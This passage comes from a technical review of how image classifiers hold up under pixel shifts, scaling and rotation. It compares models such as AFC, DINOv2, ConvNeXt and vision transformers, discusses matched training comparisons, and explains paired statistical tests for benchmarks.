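This conclusion depends on AFC's clean accuracy, which may be too low. Shifman and Weiss also quote 82.11%, the figure AFC's developers reported for the full validation set, which is 7.2 points higher. A random sample of 1,000 images would rarely be off by more than 2.7 points, but unsuitable preprocessing or a different final classifier might explain the gap. If AFC's clean accuracy were 82.11%, its worst-case accuracy would lie between 79.4% and 82.1%. That is inside ConvNeXt-L's possible range of 77.8%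 to 83.5%, so the published figures could not show which model is better (author's arithmetic).

### When the nearest neighbour changes

A network also represents each image internally as a list of numbers, typically 512 to 2,048, from which a final layer computes the class scores. Other programs often use this list directly, for example to search for similar images. To test its stability, Shifman and Weiss found each image's nearest neighbour, the image with the most similar representation among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed it. The table gives the percentage of images that kept the same nearest neighbour under every allowed shift.

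| Model | 1 pixel | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 37.21 | 6.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.33 | 10.39 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59.16 | 21.20 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 65.58 | 29.13 |
| OpenCLIP | 57.01 | 22.22 |
| DINOv2 | 62.42 | 26.91 |
| AFC | 89.77 | 55.01 |

These scores are much lower than the label scores because the test is far more sensitive. Suppose a photograph of a golf ball has a similarity of 0.912 to one training image and 0.910 to another. A tiny change in the representation can reverse their order, even though both training images show golf balls and the predicted label is not close to changing. The test doesn't measure how far the representation moved, and a collection with many near-duplicates would lower the score. After a one-pixel shift, DINOv2's nearest neighbour stayed the same for 74.94% of images on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and 62.42% on ImageNet.

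Label stability matters to someone who only needs the class, while neighbour stability matters more for image search or for training a new classifier on the representation. The two measures can rank models differently. At one pixel, OpenCLIP beats ResNet-50 by 10.7 points on neighbour stability but trails it by 1.1 on label stability. Shifman and Weiss point out that if the representation provably stays the same, the label must too. An unchanged nearest neighbour is weaker evidence, because the representation can move without changing which image is closest.

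A representation may be unstable because it records where things are as well as what they are. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used a simple linear formula to predict each patch's position from its DINOv2 features. The formula explained at least 80% of the variation in position, even though the images were microscope pictures with no preferred direction. They found much less position information in CLIP and in transformers trained with labels. Position information probably isn't the main reason the nearest neighbours changed, however, because OpenCLIP's neighbours were less stable than DINOv2's. The study also examined the features of single patches, whereas the neighbour test uses one representation for the whole image.

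### Wrap-around shifts and real ones

In a cyclic (wrap-around) shift, the pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. If a row of four pixels has brightness 2, 4, 6 and 8, a cyclic shift by one pixel gives 4, 6, 8 and 2, and the average is still 5. A crop shift brings in the next pixel of the scene instead. If that pixel has brightness 10, the row becomes 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the average rises to 7. A network that depends only on such averages is exactly invariant to the cyclic shift, but the crop shift gives it new information.

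Michaeli and colleagues prove that AFC is invariant only to cyclic shifts, and they assume ideal interpolation for fractions of a pixel. They present its robustness to other shifts as an experimental result. In Shifman and Weiss's test, AFC changed its label for 2.7% of images under some one-pixel crop shift and for 12.3% at nine pixels. A diagonal shift by one pixel replaces only 447 of the crop's 50,176 pixels, or 0.9% (author's arithmetic), so the images that failed at one pixel probably already had small margins. A perfect score on cyclic shifts is little help in estimating the number of such images.

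To make labels more stable without retraining, Shifman and Weiss use a fixed formula to choose which part of the image the network classifies. The formula scores the 140-pixel squares inside the 224-pixel image, ignoring those at the edge, and the network classifies only the square with the highest score. After a small shift, most of the same squares are still there, so the same one usually scores highest. The formula doesn't have to recognise objects, and even a random filter works. If the highest-scoring square is equally likely to be anywhere, at least 91.0% of images must keep their label after a one-pixel shift and at least 42.3% after a nine-pixel shift. With one version of the formula, DINOv2 kept its label on 98.78% and 89.45% of images, up from 93.45% and 84.16%. Its clean accuracy fell modestly, from 84.11% to 82.43%. ConvNeXt-T lost 5.4 points, which is hard to call "negligible",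 as Shifman and Weiss do. Their method covers only whole-pixel shifts, and the network receives just 39% of the image's area.

### Translation in newer models

*Alias-Free ViT* applies AFC's approach to XCiT, a type of transformer. It also tests an alternative, adaptive sampling, which chooses the positions to keep based on the image content, so a whole-pixel shift doesn't change the choice. The next table gives the accuracy of the small versions under the worst cyclic shift. These figures count only correct labels, unlike the stability scores above.

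| Model | Clean | Whole pixels, up to 6 | Half-pixel steps, up to 3 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 |
| With adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 |

The alias-free version loses almost no accuracy under shifts and has nearly the same clean accuracy as XCiT, but takes seven times as long to train. The half-pixel test is too easy for the adaptive sampling model. Any two shifts that differ by whole pixels give this model the same result, so the grid's 169 shifts amount to only four different cases (author's arithmetic). Michaeli and Soudry, who developed the alias-free version, expect adaptive sampling to do worse under arbitrary fractional shifts.

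The type of shift also affects the ranking. In tests without wrap-around, a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels. Under shifts of up to one pixel in steps of a sixth, it beat XCiT and two other transformers with features borrowed from convolutional networks. The plain transformer is about three times as large as the others, which may have helped it, but size alone can't explain why it came last in one test and did well in the other.

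In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced most of VGG-16's final layers, which treat each image position separately, with an average over all positions. On 160 ImageNet classes, this reduced the average relative loss for shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss varied periodically with shift size, and they attribute this to subsampling in the pooling layers.

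To avoid black borders, they surrounded each photograph with copies of itself before moving it. If the copies are not mirrored, the movement is a cyclic shift, so the gain may be smaller when new parts of the scene enter the frame. They tested rotation and scaling only as separate controls.

### What shifts alone leave unknown

These results don't show how the models would handle rotation, translation and scaling together. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, adding rotation changed the ranking that shifts alone had produced. Shifman and Weiss's largest shift is also only 4% of the image width, compared with 10% in the benchmark of eighteen models.

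The crop results don't set an upper limit on accuracy in most joint tests. Those tests fill the empty areas instead of bringing in real image content, so the nested-set rule doesn't apply.

Alias-free networks may also cope better with small rotations. Azulay and Weiss show that a network without aliasing gives the same average response even if parts of the image move by different amounts, provided that each part moves as a whole. A small rotation comes close to this, because all the pixels in a small region move by roughly the same amount in the same direction. But it also turns the patterns inside each region, and a network's pattern detectors may respond differently to a tilted edge. For larger angles, this change in orientation probably matters more than aliasing.

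The crop-selection method's guarantee does not hold under rotation or scaling, because these resample almost every pixel and the transformed image no longer contains exact copies of the original squares. The formula might still choose roughly the same region, particularly if it responds to large shapes, but this would need testing.

An evaluator could combine the two kinds of test by rotating and resizing each photograph and then trying the nine crops within one pixel of the centre. With 31 angles and five scale factors, this takes 1,395 predictions per image (author's arithmetic). The larger angles would still need some border fill. If the model fails on only some of the nine crops at a given angle and scale, sensitivity to tiny shifts is probably part of the cause, but if it fails on all nine, the rotation or scaling itself is the more likely cause.

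## Comparing architectures under reduced image scale and matched training

Crop shifts isolate translation, while Kirupakaran (2026) isolated scaling in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* by measuring how far images can shrink before a classifier loses a substantial part of its accuracy. The September 2026 preprint covers twenty pretrained ImageNet classifiers with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. They belong to seven families: five ResNets, five EfficientNets, three DenseNets, three ConvNeXts, two MobileNets, one ViT and one Swin.

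Let A(s) be a model's accuracy when images have s times their usual size, so that A(1) is its clean accuracy. The characteristic scale is the smallest s at which the model keeps at least a share τ of its clean accuracy:

$$S_c=\min\{\,s\in(0,1] : A(s)/A(1)\ge\tau\,\}.$$

Suppose τ is 0.9 and a model's clean accuracy is 80%, so its accuracy must stay at or above 72%. If it scores 76% at a scale of 0.8, 73% at 0.7, 68% at 0.6, and even less at smaller scales, its characteristic scale is 0.7. A low value means the model tolerates a lot of shrinking.

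### Clean accuracy, size and family

Models with higher clean accuracy had lower characteristic scales. The correlation was −0.890, with a 95% interval from −0.961 to −0.776, and it stayed below −0.84 whichever model or family Kirupakaran left out. The best-fitting line is

$$S_c = 1.639 - 1.282\,A(1),$$

with accuracy as a fraction. It gives a characteristic scale of 0.74 for a model with 70% clean accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80% (author's arithmetic). Clean accuracy accounts for 79.2% of the variation between the models.

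The number of parameters explains 37.3% of the variation when it is the only predictor. Adding it to clean accuracy raised the explained share only from 79.2% to 79.3% (p = 0.80, meaning that chance would produce an effect at least this large 80% of the time if size added nothing). Enlarging a network may still help, because larger networks tend to be more accurate and this analysis credits any benefit that comes with higher accuracy to accuracy itself. The benchmark of eighteen models also showed a closer relation with clean accuracy than with size.

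Adding the architectural family raised the explained share to 85.9%, which was not a significant increase either (p = 0.55). Distinguishing seven families takes six extra coefficients, and with so few models, six meaningless ones would explain about 35% of the remaining variation by chance. The real families explained about 32%. The study therefore gives no sign of a family effect, but it could easily have missed one. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the families would have had to explain about 63% of the remaining variation (author's arithmetic, assuming that the test also allowed for parameter count, as the printed figures imply). The ViT and Swin are also the only members of their families, so the study provides very little evidence about transformers.

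### Limits of the scale study

Kirupakaran does not state the value of τ, the scales tested or the method used to shrink the images, and offers the code only on request. An evaluator can shrink images in at least three ways: by giving the network a smaller input, by placing a smaller picture on a plain background, or by shrinking the picture and enlarging it again. The choice matters because the last method removes detail but leaves the object at its original size.

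If the study tested scales in steps of 0.1, rounding alone could move a model by 0.05 from the line, and no model is more than 0.057 away from it.

Part of the correlation comes from dividing by clean accuracy. With τ at 0.9, a model with 80% clean accuracy can lose 8 points before it misses the threshold, while one with 70% can lose only 7. Judging by how quickly Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost accuracy on smaller inputs, that extra point accounts for a difference of at most about 0.04 in characteristic scale. The fitted line gives a difference of 0.13 between the same two models, so the division probably explains less than a third of the trend (author's arithmetic). Accurate models may also have larger margins on ordinary photographs, which would help them against any mild change, not just scaling.

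All twenty models received the same preprocessing, although some normally take larger images than others. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) measured how much this can affect accuracy in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. Their largest model, the ResNet variant BiT-R152x4, had a clean accuracy of 78.16% with the standard pipeline and 84.49% with its own preprocessing, while ConvNeXt-B scored 85.53% with both. On Kirupakaran's line, a gain of 6.3 points corresponds to a change of 0.08 in characteristic scale, which is more than any model's distance from the line (author's arithmetic).

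These distances, called residuals, equal the observed characteristic scale minus the predicted one. The highest are +0.057 for Swin-T and +0.040 for EfficientNet-B1, and the lowest are −0.055 for MobileNetV2 and −0.039 for EfficientNet-B0. By the preprint's definition, a model with a larger characteristic scale needs larger images, so a positive residual means that a model tolerates shrinking worse than its accuracy suggests. Swin-T is therefore the least tolerant of the twenty for its accuracy, and MobileNetV2 the most tolerant. Kirupakaran interprets the residuals the opposite way, taking a positive one to mean better tolerance than accuracy suggests.

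The study also provides little evidence about the joint tests, because it leaves out rotation and translation and measures average accuracy at each scale instead of worst-case accuracy. Most of its characteristic scales are far below 0.9, the smallest scale in Wang and colleagues' set. A model that keeps most of its accuracy when images shrink by 40% may still misclassify many images under some combination of a 20° rotation and a 10% change in size.

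### What a claim about architecture needs

The twenty models differ in training as well as architecture, so even a strong family effect would have been hard to interpret. To attribute a difference in robustness to architecture, an evaluator needs networks with the same training data and recipe, and with similar parameter counts and computing requirements. The evaluator must then test the networks on the same images and transformation set at a documented resolution, and search equally thoroughly for each one.

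Parameter count and computation need to be checked separately. Pinto and colleagues point out that two large ViTs, one with 32-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches, both have just over 300 million parameters. But the 16-pixel model needs about four times as much computation per image, because it processes four times as many patches.

Comparing architectures on the same test images is biased if the images were chosen because one network fails on them. ImageNet-A, for example, is a set of difficult photographs selected because ResNets misclassify them, so other architectures have an advantage on it. The same bias would arise if an evaluator searched for the transformations that one model handles worst and then tested all the models on only those.

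Equal search effort means using the same query budget and settings for every model. A simple check is to double the budget and see whether any model's accuracy falls much more than the others'.

Training every architecture with the same recipe is the hardest condition to meet, because a recipe developed for one may work poorly for another. Researchers disagree about what to do in that case.

### Matched comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers

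*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, their clean accuracies were 76.9% and 76.8%.

ResNet-50 withstood a textured-patch attack better than the transformer DeiT-S once it was trained with some of the same augmentation. The attack pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% against it, and ResNet-50 initially scored 19.7%. The standard recipe for DeiT-S includes RandAug, which applies random distortions, Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. ResNet-50 had been trained without these. With RandAug and CutMix, it reached 52.4% with no change to its architecture.

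The transformer kept its lead on ImageNet-C, a set of degraded photographs that Li and colleagues also used to test their models. Bai and colleagues measured corruption error, where lower is better.

| Network and training | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT-S recipe | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 48.0 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the transformer's architecture, not the training recipe, is the key to this gap. The remaining difference favours that view, but the best recipe for ResNet-50 closed 5.6 of the 9.9 points (author's arithmetic), so training accounts for more than half of the original gap.

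Experiments by Bai and colleagues also show that training two architectures with the same recipe can favour one of them. Switching ResNet-50 to AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT-S uses, lowered its clean accuracy by 1.0 point and raised its corruption error by 2.4. In a separate experiment with adversarial training, DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy when trained with the ResNet recipe. The models also can't be matched in every respect at once. After 300 passes through the training data, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, so Bai and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S.

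*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trained every network with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. With a different kind of convolution, ResNet matched the transformer's accuracy on clean images but remained clearly less robust. After further redesign, convolutional networks outperformed the transformer on unusual images, so the earlier gap was not a general weakness of convolution.

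Pinto and colleagues argue that using the same training recipe for both kinds of network can harm the performance of either. They used published models pretrained on the same data (the larger version of ImageNet) and kept each family's own recipe. The next table gives their results for three models of similar size, including accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

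| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 88 | 85.53 | 62.46 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 87 | 84.71 | 59.63 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86 | 78.01 | 43.15 |

On ImageNet-R, the two transformers are 16.5 points apart, while the better one is only 2.8 points behind the convolutional network (author's arithmetic). Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner across all their tests.

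Changing the preprocessing reversed one of their comparisons. On ImageNet-A, BiT-R152x4 trailed ConvNeXt-B by 21.8 points with the standard pipeline but led it by 5.9 with BiT's own preprocessing (author's arithmetic).

Both approaches are defensible. Pinto and colleagues' approach suits someone choosing among finished models, but it can't isolate the effect of architecture. Bai and colleagues' method is better for that, particularly when they look for the best training recipe for each network instead of imposing the same one on all of them.

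*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on how much the recipe matters. It uses an image generator to create 14 changes of style or weather, such as a painted look or heavy snow, at several strengths. One comparison covers five models of similar size trained on the same data. The score is the rise in a model's error divided by the rise for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so lower is better.

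| Model | Type | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | state-space model | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | transformer | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 0.790 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models, which process the patches as a sequence without comparing every pair, are more robust than the other types, but their evidence is a single model with a small lead. DeiT3 and ViT are both base-size transformers with 16-pixel patches and differ mainly in their training recipes, yet the gap between them is nearly as large as that between the best and worst models. The same ViT architecture scored 0.636 when pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels. Grouping models by training data is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of architecture.

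The ranking also changed with the strength of the effect. Under the painting style, ViT did better than the others when the effect was weak and worse when it was strong. Rankings in geometric tests could also depend on the strength of the transformation, so an evaluator should compare models at several ranges of rotation, translation and scale.

None of these four comparisons tests rotation, translation or scaling. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested rotations and shifts on both kinds of network, but Bai and colleagues object that the models in that study differed in capacity. The matched comparisons are useful here mainly as a warning about training. RandAug's distortions normally include rotations and shifts, so training with it already exposes a network to some of the transformations in a geometric test.

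### Changing only the positional encoding

An experiment that changes a single component avoids most of these difficulties. A transformer's attention layers don't account for the order of the image patches, so the network needs a positional encoding to represent each patch's position. Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, trained pairs of small vision transformers that differed only in this encoding. One network in each pair learned a fixed set of numbers for every position, and the other computed its encoding from similarities between the patches. The researchers trained both on upright images only and tested them on rotated ones. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

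| Test images | Similarity-based encoding | Learned encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows, 5° | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Arrows, 25° | 82.5 | 33.5 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST), 5° | 84.69 | 76.69 |
| Clothing, 15° | 64.56 | 58.21 |
| Clothing, 30° | 23.84 | 32.84 |

The encoding clearly matters for the arrows. All ten arrow accuracies in the paper are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test images per angle instead of the stated 4,000. Even with 200 images, a gap of 49 points is far too large to be chance.

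The clothing results are much weaker evidence. The tables give no accuracy for upright images, so the 8-point lead at 5° may only mean that one network was better at recognising clothes. Both networks' accuracy at 15° was 76% of their accuracy at 5° (author's arithmetic), and at 30° the other network was ahead.

Santomauro and colleagues also prove that the similarity-based encoding changes at most in proportion to the rotation. However, in the proof they rotate the list of numbers that represents each patch, whereas rotating a picture moves content from one patch to another. A learned encoding doesn't change at all when the picture rotates, so this kind of stability can't explain why it did worse.

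In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) used more realistic images, from 100 ImageNet classes, and trained four copies of each network. Under heavy JPEG compression, networks with either a learned encoding or a fixed encoding made of sine waves lost about 43% of their accuracy. Networks with a rotary encoding, which builds position into the comparison between patches, lost about 30%, and those with no encoding lost about 66%.

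Mannes also ran a control in which the network had an encoding but received the patches in a new random order at every training step. It also lost about 66%. An encoding therefore helps only if the network can learn which position each number stands for.

Mannes tested only compression and blur and makes no claim about spatial changes. The effect could even reverse under spatial changes, because a network that ties its features to fixed positions may perform worse when the content moves. One could test this by training the same transformer on ImageNet several times with each encoding and running the same joint search on every copy.

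### Three ways to allow for clean accuracy

Even well-matched networks rarely have the same clean accuracy, and how an evaluator adjusts for the difference can determine which one ranks higher. The next table shows three invented models. Their expected worst-case accuracy is twice their clean accuracy minus 110, based on an invented line fitted to many other models.

| Model | Clean | Worst-case | Share of clean accuracy retained | Expected worst-case | Residual |
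|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 56 | 65.9% | 60 | −4 |
| B | 80 | 54 | 67.5% | 50 | +4 |
| C | 72 | 44 | 61.1% | 34 | +10 |

Model A has the highest worst-case accuracy, B retains the largest share of its clean accuracy, and C exceeds expectations by the most.

Model A is normally the best choice for practical use, because it classifies the most images correctly under every transformation. Model C misclassifies 56% of the images despite its residual of +10.

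When the transformation set includes the unchanged image, the share retained is exactly the share of initially correct images that remain correctly classified under the transformations. The ratio in Kirupakaran's definition lacks this property, because a model can misclassify an image at full size but classify it correctly at a smaller size. Dividing by clean accuracy also does not remove its influence, since the share retained still rose with clean accuracy in the eighteen-model benchmark.

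Residuals remove the linear trend, so they are useful for finding designs to examine more closely. But they depend on which other models were used to fit the line. If those models had unusually weak training, an ordinary model would have a positive residual. Residuals are also less reliable at the ends of the range. The invented line predicts a worst-case accuracy of zero for a model with 55% clean accuracy, so almost any such model would have a positive residual.

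A comparison should report clean and worst-case accuracy for every model, since readers can calculate the other measures from them.

### A paired test on shared images

Suppose an evaluator searches for failures of two other invented models, D and E, on the same 500 images. A model counts as correct on an image if the search finds no failure.

| | E correct | E wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D correct | 220 | 40 |
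| D wrong | 20 | 220 |

Model D classifies 260 images correctly (52%) and Model E classifies 240 correctly (48%). Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval of ±6.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A paired test ignores the 440 images on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, each of the other 60 would be like a fair coin toss between D and E, and a split of 40 to 20 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The 95% range for the difference also narrows to ±3.0 points.

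A reader could not have learned this from the two accuracies alone. If D had been right and E wrong on 120 images, and the reverse on 100, the accuracies would still be 52% and 48%, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time. A benchmark should therefore publish at least both disagreement counts for each pair of models.

Testing both models on the same images also helps with the other measures. To get a range for the difference in the share retained, the evaluator can draw 500 images at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference using both models' clean and worst-case results for each drawn image. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times. In a test with random transformations, both models should also receive the same angle, shift and scale for each image, so that neither gets easier transformations.

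Pairing the results image by image makes much smaller differences measurable. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers to rely on corresponding parts of a picture before and after a geometric transformation. Mean accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B. If each model were tested on one transformed copy of each of the 50,000 validation images, treating the results as independent samples would give a 95% range of up to ±0.6 points, too wide to establish either gain. If the original and fine-tuned versions disagreed on 4% of the images, pairing would reduce the range to about ±0.2 points (author's arithmetic).

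A benchmark that compares many models needs a stricter significance threshold. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about eight pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level by chance (author's arithmetic).

A paired test also compares two trained networks, not two architectures. The same architecture retrained from a different random start will fail on somewhat different images. To support a claim about architecture, the evaluator needs several trained copies of each, as in Mannes's experiment, and the difference between architectures has to be clearly larger than the differences between copies of the same architecture.
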